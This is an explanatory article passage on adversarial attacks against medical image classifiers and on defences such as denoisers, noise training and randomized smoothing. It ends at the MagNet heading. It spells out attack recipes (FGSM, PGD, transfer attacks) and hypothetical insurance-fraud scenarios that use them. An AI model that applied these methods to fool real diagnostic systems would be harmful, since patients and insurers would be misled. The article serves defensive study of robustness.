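# Denoising and feature-alignment defences for medical image classifiers

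## Medical image classifiers and the two kinds of noise

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a picture of part of the body, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a diagnosis. Almost all of them are now neural networks trained on thousands of labelled images. On some narrow tasks they match specialists. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first classifier that makes a diagnosis without a clinician, a system that detects diabetic eye disease.

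A change to the pixels that is too small for a doctor to notice can make a medical image classifier get a wrong answer where it would have got a right one. Some of these changes come from scanners, cameras and file compression, and others come from attackers who compute them to cause errors. Denoising defences try to remove the change, either before the image reaches the classifier or inside the network. Feature-alignment defences leave the change in the image and train the network to process the noisy image as if it were clean.

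### From pixels to a diagnosis

A dermatologist might photograph a harmless mole through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier held against the skin. Cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, the photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255.

A convolutional network turns these numbers into a diagnosis in stages. The first layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter gives a high output wherever the pixels match its pattern, such as an edge between brown and pink. Later layers do the same to the outputs of earlier ones, so they detect larger patterns, such as a streak or a ragged border. The outputs of these inner layers are the image's features. The last stage weights and combines the features into one score per diagnosis, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum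 to one, say 0.94 for benign and 0.06 for melanoma.

Developers rarely train a medical image classifier from scratch. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, took ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network already trained on everyday photographs from ImageNet, replaced its top layer, and continued training it on medical images. Training uses a loss, L(f(x), y), which measures how wrong the network f is about an image x whose true label is y. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to move each parameter to raise the loss, and then moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

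Many tests on skin and chest images use three public collections. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive holds dermoscopic photographs of moles and skin cancers, and its challenges have produced several benchmark sets. HAM10000 contains about 10,000 dermoscopic photographs in seven diagnostic classes and is part of the ISIC archive, so results on the two are not fully independent. ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), contains 112,120 frontal chest X-rays of 30,805 patients, with labels for up to 14 diseases, according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

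### Noise by accident and noise by design

Natural noise is unintended image degradation, such as sensor noise, blur or JPEG compression blocks. Adversarial noise is a small change that someone computes to make a particular classifier err. The two can be equally faint, and the damage depends on how the noise is arranged.

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, computed adversarial noise for classifiers of eye photographs, chest X-rays and lymph-node slides. As a control, they shuffled the same noise values at random among the pixels. They scored the classifiers by AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The eye classifiers scored 0.86 on clean images, 0.85 with the shuffled noise and 0.44 with the adversarial noise. On the lymph-node slides, the score was 0.87 both on clean images and with the shuffled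 noise, and 0.56 with the adversarial noise.

The imagined attacker is usually someone who stands to gain money. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) describe a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. If insurers responded to such fraud by requiring a classifier to confirm from a photograph that a mole needs surgery, a dishonest dermatologist could add adversarial noise to the photograph of a harmless mole, get "melanoma" as the answer, and bill for the removal. In *Reversing Skin Cancer Adversarial Examples by Multiscale Diffusive and Denoising Aggregation Mechanism*, Wang, Li and Shen (2022) imagine a patient who alters the photographs before sending them to the insurer.

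Sending in a picture of someone else's melanoma would be simpler than adding adversarial noise, but an insurer can check a new image against the patient's earlier ones. Finlayson and colleagues point out that skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, and adversarial noise leaves the identifying marks intact. An insurer could also add noise itself, altering photographs of mildly diseased eyes so that fewer patients qualify for surgery it has to cover. These cases are hypothetical, but Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate of up to $272 billion for medical fraud in 2011.

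### How an attacker computes the noise

Training changes the network's parameters and leaves the image alone. An attack does the reverse. It holds the parameters fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each of the 150,528 values in the mole photograph, whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower level would make the network more wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

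$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

The sign function keeps the gradient's direction, +1 or −1, and discards its size. Every value therefore moves up or down by ε, the perturbation budget, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel. In the rare case of a zero gradient, the value stays the same. With ε = 1, a red value of 143 becomes 142 or 144. The attacker then clips the results to the range 0 to 255. Each change is small, but all of them push the loss up at once.

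One step is crude, because the gradient at the original image is a good guide only close to that image. Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio therefore repeated the step in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\right)\right)$$

Here x⁰ is the clean image, α is the step size, and Π moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the edge of the permitted range. Kurakin and his co-authors changed each value by one level per step and, for a budget of 8, took ten steps. This is the basic iterative method (BIM), also called iterated FGSM (IFGSM). Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same formula but usually starts from a random point inside the budget. The number in a name such as PGD-20 is the number of steps.

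Recomputing the gradient makes an attack more effective. The skin classifier that Ma and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy (the share of unaltered images classified correctly) of 87.62%. With an attack budget of 1/255, its robust accuracy (the same share for attacked images) was 29.98% under FGSM and 0.43% under PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step.

Two other attacks are common. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses optimisation to search for the smallest change that makes a wrong diagnosis score higher than the right one. AutoAttack, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, runs a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients, and counts an answer as robust only if none of the four changes it.

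### How much change a specialist notices

A perturbation budget is hard to interpret without knowing which changes people can see. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested this with radiologists and retinal specialists in *Robust convolutional neural networks against adversarial attacks on medical images*. They prepared 100 pairs for each type of image. Half of the pairs showed the same image twice, and half showed an original beside a version attacked with PGD-20. At ε = 1, the specialists spotted 4% of the altered chest X-rays and 19% of the altered retinal photographs. At ε = 2, they spotted 92% of both. They almost never reported a difference between identical images.

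Shi and colleagues give no unit for ε. They scale pixels from 0 to 1, and on that scale a budget of 1 would let an attacker turn the whole X-ray white, a change radiologists would be unlikely to overlook 96% of the time. The numbers make sense only as levels out of 255. Bortsova and colleagues provide a cross-check, having judged by eye that a budget of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 levels, was subtle but already visible on X-rays. Readers have to make such conversions throughout this literature, because a budget of 0.02 would be about 5 levels on a scale from 0 to 1.

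The 92% probably overstates how well specialists would spot altered images in practice, because they had the original next to the altered copy, and an insurer's reviewer would have only the one image. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, five breast imaging specialists judged mammograms one at a time, marking each as real, not real or unsure, but the fakes came from a generative network, which is a different kind of attack. When people see only one image, the threshold for noticing faint pixel noise may well be above 2 levels.

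There is a floor as well. An ordinary 8-bit file stores whole levels only, so it cannot hold a change of less than half a level, because rounding restores the original. Some published attacks operate below that floor. Ma and colleagues brought a chest X-ray classifier down to 0.56% accuracy with PGD at a budget of 0.3/255. That is strong evidence of how sensitive the network is and weak evidence of what a fraudster could do with an ordinary image file. (Hospital X-ray formats often store finer steps, so the floor may be lower there.)

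### What the attacker knows

The formulas above need the gradient, and hence the network's parameters. An attack that uses the parameters is a white-box attack, and one made without them is a black-box attack. There are two main kinds of black-box attack. If the system accepts images and returns probabilities, the attacker can make small changes to an image and estimate the gradient from how the probabilities change. Otherwise, the attacker can train a substitute model, compute the noise on that, and apply it to the target, where it may still work. This is called a transfer attack. Usage varies, and *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "black-box" only for attackers who can query the model and "no-box" for those who cannot.

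Finlayson and colleagues tried white-box and transfer attacks on the same classifiers. White-box PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs. The transfer attack, which used noise from a separately trained network of the same architecture, reduced accuracy to 0.01% on retinal photographs, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin photographs.

Noise transfers better when the substitute model closely resembles the target. When the substitute and target had the same architecture and had both started from ImageNet training, the AUC of Bortsova's eye classifiers fell from 0.94 to 0.00. When both had started from random parameters, it fell from 0.86 to 0.44. When a randomly started substitute attacked an ImageNet-trained target, it fell from 0.94 to 0.80. Training a substitute of the same architecture on different patients also weakened the attack. Robust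 accuracy under a "transfer attack" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper describes the substitute.

*Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that attackers who lack medical images can use everyday photographs to compute universal noise, a single pattern that fools a classifier on many different images. The reported attack works when the classifier was first trained on such photographs.

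An attacker may know the classifier without knowing about the defence. Suppose the insurer puts a denoiser g in front of the classifier, so that the diagnosis of the mole is now f(g(x)). A defence-unaware attacker computes the noise from the gradient of L(f(x), y), as if g did not exist, and the denoiser may remove it. A defence-aware attacker uses the gradient of L(f(g(x)), y) to search for noise that survives the denoising. Both may hold every parameter of f, so a paper can accurately describe either attack as white-box with respect to the classifier, but the difference between them is important. In their summary of the general literature, Bortsova and colleagues write that almost all proposed countermeasures stop only some attacks, hardly work against extremely small changes, or fail easily once the attacker knows about them.

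### Robustness that is only apparent

Even a defence-aware attack can fail when the system is still vulnerable. Suppose g rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Changing a value from 100 to 101 then has no effect on g's output, since both round to 96. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow. Harmful changes still exist, because changing a value from 103 to 105 moves the output from 96 to 112. This is called gradient masking, where the system appears robust because the attack cannot find useful gradients. Finlayson and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner quickly broke a series of promising defences of this type.

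Masking often leaves traces in a table of results. Normally iterated attacks do more harm than FGSM, and larger budgets do more harm than smaller ones, as *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* found on cancer images. Three departures from the normal pattern should make a reader suspicious:

- A one-step attack beats an iterated one. Both work within the same budget, and the iterated attack has a fresh gradient at every step, so it ought to do at least as well.
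- A transfer attack beats a white-box one. An attacker who has the parameters could always ignore them and use the transferred noise, so extra knowledge cannot make the best possible attack weaker.
- Accuracy rises as the budget grows. Every change that a budget of 1 permits is also permissible under a budget of 2.

None of these is proof. Comparing one-step and iterated attacks is informative only when both are white-box. In Bortsova's transfer tests on undefended eye classifiers, FGSM lowered the AUC to 0.44 and PGD only to 0.56 at the same budget. The usual explanation is that many steps fit the noise too closely to the substitute model. Shi and colleagues remark that accuracy may also rise beyond some budget, probably because a larger budget brings larger steps (theirs were a quarter of the budget) and the attack then misses the best solution. This would be a flaw in the attack, not in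 the network's gradients. Whether the problem is the gradients or the attack, the measured accuracy is too high.

### Medical images compared with photographs

Ma and colleagues argue that medical classifiers are easier to fool than classifiers of everyday photographs. In their tests, PGD, BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack all reduced accuracy to below 1% on retinal, chest and skin images with budgets of 1/255 or less, whereas attacks on photographs, they write, often need more than 8/255. One reason they give is that some medical images have rich texture over much of their area, which enlarges the regions where a small change affects the output. The more important reason, in their view, is that networks built to distinguish a thousand kinds of object are oversized for a two-way medical question, and the loss of an oversized network rises very steeply around each image. Their plots of the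 loss around individual images fit this explanation. Dong and colleagues repeat in their survey that medical images can be more vulnerable to attack, but they cite earlier papers, including Finlayson's, rather than measuring this themselves.

The comparison with photographs is uneven, though. Ma and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which succeed if they produce any wrong answer. Their figure of 8/255 comes from another paper and concerns targeted attacks, which have to produce one chosen wrong answer, a much harder task among ImageNet's thousand classes. Untargeted attacks often succeed on photographs too. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of about 63% to 69% for FGSM on ImageNet at budgets from 2 to 32. The skin classifier's error rate under FGSM at 1/255 was close to that, at 70%, but the retinal and chest classifiers do look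 worse, at 98% or more.

In a fairer test, Shi and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on chest X-rays and another on two classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs. The two classifiers used the same image size and had almost the same clean accuracy, but the X-ray classifier did worse when both were attacked with PGD-20. Some of the gap may come from enlarging the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels wide to 224, which leaves them very smooth. In the same experiments, smoothing the images with a Gaussian filter before training made the classifiers harder to attack.

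How a model is built also matters. In Bortsova's main experiments, ImageNet training made noise transfer more readily between classifiers of eye photographs and between classifiers of chest X-rays, but less readily between classifiers of lymph-node slides. The nature of medical images alone does not easily explain this difference. Undefended medical classifiers clearly fail at budgets of about one level, but these studies do not establish how much of the failure comes from the images and how much from oversized networks and shared pre-training.

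Ma and colleagues found another difference, in the features. On medical images, adversarial noise moved the features so far from their normal values that simple detectors trained on those features distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUC above 0.98 in every test. They report that on photographs, the best detectors often score below 0.80 against some of the same attacks. An attacker can adapt to this as well. Dong and colleagues describe a method by Yao and colleagues that adds a constraint to the attack so that the altered image's features stay among those of clean images.

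## Why robustness to random noise is not robustness to an attacker

Simple arithmetic shows that, for inputs with as many values as an image, robustness to random noise mostly does not carry over to an attacker's changes. Several defences, including the neighbour loss of Xue and colleagues (2019), train on random noise in the hope that it will. They use noise because drawing random numbers takes less computation than adversarial training, which runs an attack on every image.

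### The linear case

Take the simplest possible classifier. It multiplies each of the d = 150,528 values in the mole photograph by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "melanoma" if the total is above zero:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i + b$$

Suppose every weight has the same size a, some positive and some negative. An attacker with budget ε raises each value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers each value that has a negative weight by ε. Every one of these changes adds εa to the score, so together they move it by

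$$\Delta_{\text{attack}} = \epsilon d a$$

No other change within the budget moves the score further. Now let chance pick each change instead, uniformly between −ε and ε. Such a draw has variance ε²/3, so each weighted change contributes a²ε²/3 to the variance of the score. The variances of independent draws add up, which gives a standard deviation of

$$\Delta_{\text{random}} = \sqrt{d \cdot \frac{a^2\epsilon^2}{3}} = \epsilon a \sqrt{\frac{d}{3}}$$

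With a budget of one level, the attacker moves the score by 150,528a, while random noise typically moves it by about 224a. The ratio of the two is √(3d) = 672.

Random noise moves the score much less than an attacker does because most of its effects cancel. Each pixel's random change is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so the net change typically grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. Similarly, 100 coin tosses typically leave an excess of about 10 heads or tails, and 10,000 tosses leave an excess of about 100. An attacker who knows the sign of every weight can make every pixel push the score in the same direction, so the total grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The chance that random noise pushes the score in the harmful direction by even a hundredth of the attacker's amount is about one in 100 billion.

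Suppose training on noise of up to one level leaves the harmless mole four standard deviations from the boundary, so that noise flips the diagnosis about once in 30,000 draws. That margin is 896a, which an attacker can cross with a budget of 896/150,528, or about 0.006 levels. For a margin of four standard deviations to stop an attacker with a budget of one level, the training noise would have to range over ±168 levels, which would obscure most of the photograph.

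Equal weights are the best case for the attacker. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved that for any linear classifier the attacker's advantage over uniform noise is, up to constants, the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio is √d = 388 for equal weights and about 310 for weights that point in a random direction. The additional √3 in 672 comes from measuring the noise by its standard deviation. If the classifier uses only one pixel, random noise cannot cancel across pixels, and it does about as much harm as an attack.

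The random changes must also be independent to cancel. Noise that shifts a whole patch of pixels together cancels less where the weights in the patch share a sign, so some natural noise can do more harm than this arithmetic suggests.

### Curved decision boundaries

Real networks are not linear. If they were, the gradient would be the same everywhere, so FGSM would find the worst change in one step and PGD could not improve on it. But PGD did far more damage than FGSM on Ma's skin classifier.

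Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the linear result to curved boundaries. They measure a change by its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) rather than by the largest change to any pixel. Let r* be the length of the shortest change that moves an image across the decision boundary, where two diagnoses score equally. If the boundary is flat enough, a change in a random direction must have a length of about √d × r* to cross it.

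They also treat a case in between, where the attacker may use only a randomly chosen set of m directions but picks the best change within them. The shortest successful change then has length r_S, and with high probability

$$0.875\sqrt{\zeta_1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r^* \;\le\; r_S \;\le\; 1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r^*$$

The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ do not depend on d. They are close to 1 once m reaches a few hundred, but much further from 1 when m = 1. The proof requires the boundary between each pair of classes to be smooth and have low curvature. Fawzi and his co-authors define the curvature κ as one divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary at its tightest point on either side. For every competing class near enough to matter, κ times the distance to that class's boundary must be at most (0.2/ζ₂)(m/d).

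This is a strict condition. The ball's radius must be at least 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary when m is 1% of d, and more than 750,000 times that distance for a single random direction and the mole photograph. Nobody can compute κ for a large network, so Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary, and the curvature in some of those slices met the condition for m at 0.1% of d. They also tested the prediction on four networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With m between 1% and 100% of d, the average length they measured was 1.00 to 1.10 times √(d/m) r*. The evidence is therefore very good for partly random attacks but more limited for purely random noise. Franceschi and colleagues later covered uniform noise under a weaker condition, that the boundary near its closest point to the image lies between two parallel flat sheets.

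The result for partly random attacks suggests that a defence can block most of an attacker's options and still give limited protection. If a defence removed 99% of the directions at random, the attacker's shortest change would become only ten times longer.

### How much protection better noise robustness buys

The same geometry gives defenders some hope. If one boundary causes both kinds of error, a defence that moves it away to reduce errors under noise also moves it away from the attacker. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out the exchange rate. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. For a linear classifier, the distance to the nearest error is

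$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. In their example, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, but it does determine how far away a typical noisy copy lies. For the mole photograph that distance is σ√d = 38.8, about 167 times the distance to the nearest error.

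A change of one level to every value of the mole photograph has a length of √d/255 = 1.52. With this conversion, and equal weights again, the formula shows what better noise robustness is worth at σ = 0.1:

| Noisy copies misclassified | Distance to nearest error | Attacker's budget, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
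| about 1 in 10⁵² | 1.52 | 1.00 |

Cutting the error rate under noise by a factor of ten thousand roughly doubles the budget the attacker needs, which is a real but small gain in protection. The other way to gain distance is to keep the error rate at 1% and raise σ, but a budget of one level would then require noise with a standard deviation of 167 levels.

Neural networks follow the linear formula surprisingly closely. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. An adversarially trained network departed from the formula the most, with its nearest errors farther away than the formula predicted from its noise robustness. Training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training each improved both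 noise robustness and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training improved noise robustness more, and adversarial training increased the distance more.

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for any classifier, however curved its boundary. If the error rate under noise is μ, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This gives an upper bound on robustness but no lower bound. A high error rate under noise guarantees that attacks on noisy images will succeed, but a low rate does not rule out a small region of errors right beside the image. Random noise almost never lands in such a region, whereas PGD searches for it. A noise test is therefore better at exposing a bad defence than at confirming a good one. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and a denoiser,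 and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

Robustness to random noise is also a weaker requirement because it can reduce accuracy less than robustness to an attacker does. For linear regression with Gaussian data, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that the loss of accuracy from requiring robustness to random noise vanishes as the number of dimensions grows. In this setting, the loss from requiring robustness to an attacker does not vanish.

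Some defences add noise at diagnosis as well as in training, so that the attacker cannot know exactly which image the network will process. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, tried this on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of about 8 levels. Robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 25.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.5% to 68.5%. Against an attack that averages its gradients over many random draws, robust accuracy was only 12.0%, so about half of the gain depended on the attacker ignoring the randomness. According to their theory, added noise helps when the harmful images around the attacked one form a thin filament, because a random shift usually leaves it. If they fill a large ball instead, the shifted image usually stays inside.

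### Randomized smoothing

Noise can also yield a proven guarantee, if the system takes a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f. They make many copies of the image, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classify them all with f, and return the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change shorter than

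$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result of the vote, whatever the attacker knows and however f works inside.

Suppose f classifies 99% of the noisy copies of the mole as benign and 1% as melanoma, with σ = 0.25. Then R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.58. An attacker could change a single value by 148 levels, or 100 values by 14 levels each, and the vote would still be "benign".

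Nobody knows where the 1% of melanoma answers lie, so the proof uses the worst classifier that fits the vote. That classifier puts them all behind a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the photograph 2.33σ towards the boundary lowers the benign share to exactly 50%, and under any other arrangement the same move leaves the share at least that high. With two classes, the formula is the same as Ford's, because both describe a flat boundary.

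The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies of the image. Training on noise helps f classify those copies well, but a network that trains on noise and then classifies the image once has no such guarantee. Voting also does not make every classifier more robust. Cohen and colleagues show that if f is linear, the smoothed classifier gives exactly the same answers as f.

Certification is slow and reduces accuracy. Certifying each ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for an ordinary prediction from 100 copies. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correct and robust at a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier that was 67% accurate on unaltered images. At a radius of 2.0, their best result was 19%.

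These radii look smaller when converted to per-pixel budgets. Spread evenly over all 150,528 pixel values, the mole's radius of 0.58 allows a change of 0.38 levels in each, too little for an ordinary 8-bit file to store. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that when every pixel value gets independent noise of a fixed strength, the largest per-pixel budget that votes can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) found a similar limit for any noise distribution. As d grows, the noise needed to certify a fixed per-pixel budget eventually overwhelms the image.

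Uniform noise does far worse. If it ranges over ±b, the certifiable budget is below 2b/d, which for noise of ±64 levels on the mole photograph is less than 0.001 levels. The noisy copies fill a box that is 128 levels wide along each of 150,528 axes. If every value shifts by one level, the old and new boxes still share 127/128 of their width along each axis, but multiplying that fraction over all the axes leaves practically no shared volume, so votes from the first box are no evidence about the second. These theorems limit what votes alone can prove, and a particular network may be more robust than its certificate.

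Cohen and colleagues partly address this by noting that larger images tolerate stronger noise, because the noise averages out across neighbouring pixels, so σ can grow with resolution. This helps when the diagnosis depends on large shapes, but it should help less when the diagnosis depends on fine detail, such as tiny calcium deposits in a mammogram. Another remedy is to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, give state-of-the-art results in this role. The skin-cancer defence of Wang, Li and Shen also combines added noise with denoising.

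### Newer theories of why adversarial examples exist

The geometry described so far links errors under random noise to errors under attack, but it does not explain why the decision boundary lies so close to ordinary images. Theorists have not settled this question. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes robustness as a distant goal for large modern systems, and the theory needed to prove it as even more distant.

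Some earlier theorems implied that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions, but they assume that each class of images spreads fairly evenly through the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this assumption on photographs of seeds and food and on AI-generated images. They found that real classes occupy a tiny share of the space, and that this share shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. The theorems therefore don't apply to these classes, and robust classifiers may be possible in principle.

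Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution. Fooling a seed classifier built on OpenAI's CLIP image encoder for 90% of images required a typical change per value of about 0.34 levels at 64 × 64 pixels, but only about 0.11 at 400 × 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute adversarial examples to what networks learn. They collected images that a network confidently assigns to a class by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the class probability passed a threshold, usually 0.9. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they estimated that these images vary in over 130,000 of the 150,528 available independent directions, while natural images of one class vary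 in about 20. Because volume grows exponentially with dimension, the network confidently assigns exponentially more images to a class than a person would, which they call "exponential misalignment". A region that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every image, including images of other classes.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions. Even the most robust network's regions had about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images. The correlation fits the theory, but the measurements are partly circular. If a network becomes confident after a tiny step from the starting noise, the collected images are still mostly noise, which varies in every direction. A high dimension may then just reflect a short distance. Salvatore and colleagues derive the link from dimension to distance only for a simplified model with ellipsoidal regions.

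A competing explanation is that concepts interfere with each other inside the network. ResNet-18 distinguishes ImageNet's 1,000 classes using 512 features, so the directions that represent the classes have to overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one concept then slightly activates others. Ordinary images activate few concepts, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many so that their interference adds up, much as the pixel changes do in the linear case.

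Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks with a known amount of overlap between features and found that PGD produced almost exactly the changes their theory predicted. As the overlaps in different networks became more alike, the success rate of transfer attacks rose from 5% to 98%. This could help explain why adversarial noise transferred so well between Bortsova's eye classifiers when both started from the same ImageNet training. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause, partly because adversarial training changed the amount of it in a ResNet-18.

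The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that evidence of this kind comes either from models whose features are known in advance or from indirect measurements in trained networks. A medical classifier that only separates benign moles from melanomas does not have to fit many classes into its last layer, so any harmful overlap would have to be in earlier layers, where it is much harder to measure.

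## Denoisers placed in front of the classifier

A denoiser g cleans the image before it reaches the classifier f, which stays unchanged. This is attractive in medicine because a hospital can keep the classifier it has already validated, whereas adversarial training would mean replacing it.

### The denoising auto-encoder

An auto-encoder is a network that copies an image to its output by way of a compressed version. The encoder e turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder d rebuilds the image from the code. The narrow point between them is the bottleneck. In a denoising auto-encoder, the input is a noisy image and the target is the clean one. For N training images x₁ to x_N, each with its own random noise η, training minimises the reconstruction loss

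$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| x_i - d\left(e(x_i + \eta_i)\right) \right\|^2$$

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the rebuilt image and the clean one, summed over the pixels and averaged over the images. The encoder's code is too small to hold every pixel value, so it can keep only patterns that recur across the training images, such as the border and colouring of a mole. Random speckle has no recurring pattern and mostly disappears, but small real details can disappear too.

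According to *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), this network was first used to find good starting parameters for training deep networks. Gu and Rigazio (2014) were the first to propose it as a defence, in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*.

### The argument from a low-dimensional surface

The case for putting such a network in front of a classifier rests on three premises:

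1. Clean images lie on or near a surface (mathematicians call it a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images.
2. Adversarial noise moves an image off this surface, into a region where the classifier had no training data.
3. The denoiser moves the image back to the point on the surface where it started, or close to it.

If all three held, the defence would be a good one even against an attacker who knew about it. Suppose the surface is flat, and let P be the operation that moves any image to the nearest point on it. Clean images stay where they are. A linear classifier with weights w then gives the score

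$$s(Px) = w \cdot Px + b = (Pw) \cdot x + b$$

The defended system is therefore another linear classifier, with weights Pw, and an attacker with budget ε can move its score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Pw. The attacker can no longer use the part of w that points away from the surface. If the surface had 20 dimensions and w pointed in a random direction, Pw would have about 1% of the length of w, and the attacker would need a budget almost 90 times as large. A trained classifier would gain less, because its weights must point partly along the surface, where the diagnoses differ.

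The evidence for the low-dimensional surface is fairly good. Salvatore estimated about 20 dimensions for one ImageNet class. The argument may suit radiology even better, since *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning* (Mazurowski, 2022) found that sets of radiological images generally have fewer intrinsic dimensions than sets of everyday photographs.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) confirms that ordinary adversarial images lie off the surface, but it also shows that an attacker with an approximate model of the surface can compute adversarial images that stay on it. Such an attack would change the mole photograph only in ways that real moles differ, and the classifier would still get it wrong. A perfect denoiser would leave this image unchanged. The paper treats robustness to these changes as essentially ordinary generalisation,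 so the remedy would be a better classifier or more data.

The third premise is the weakest. An auto-encoder learns to undo the noise in its training set, and random noise almost never points in the directions an attacker would choose, so the reconstruction loss doesn't control what the network does in those directions. This may matter little for ordinary scanner noise, but an attacker can also compute noise against the denoiser, since it is a neural network too.

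In 2014, Gu and Rigazio found that an auto-encoder trained only on Gaussian noise removed adversarial noise almost as well as one trained on adversarial noise. But when they attacked the auto-encoder and classifier as a single network, it was easier to fool than the classifier alone, requiring even smaller changes to the input.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, measured the effect on APE-GAN, a denoiser that learns to turn attacked images into natural-looking ones. Their attacked images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before APE-GAN restored them and 5.8 afterward. Faint lines in the attacked image became stronger in the restored one. Moving an image to the nearest point of a flat surface can never take it farther from a clean image on that surface, so against this attack APE-GAN was not making the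 kind of move the argument requires.

### MagNet

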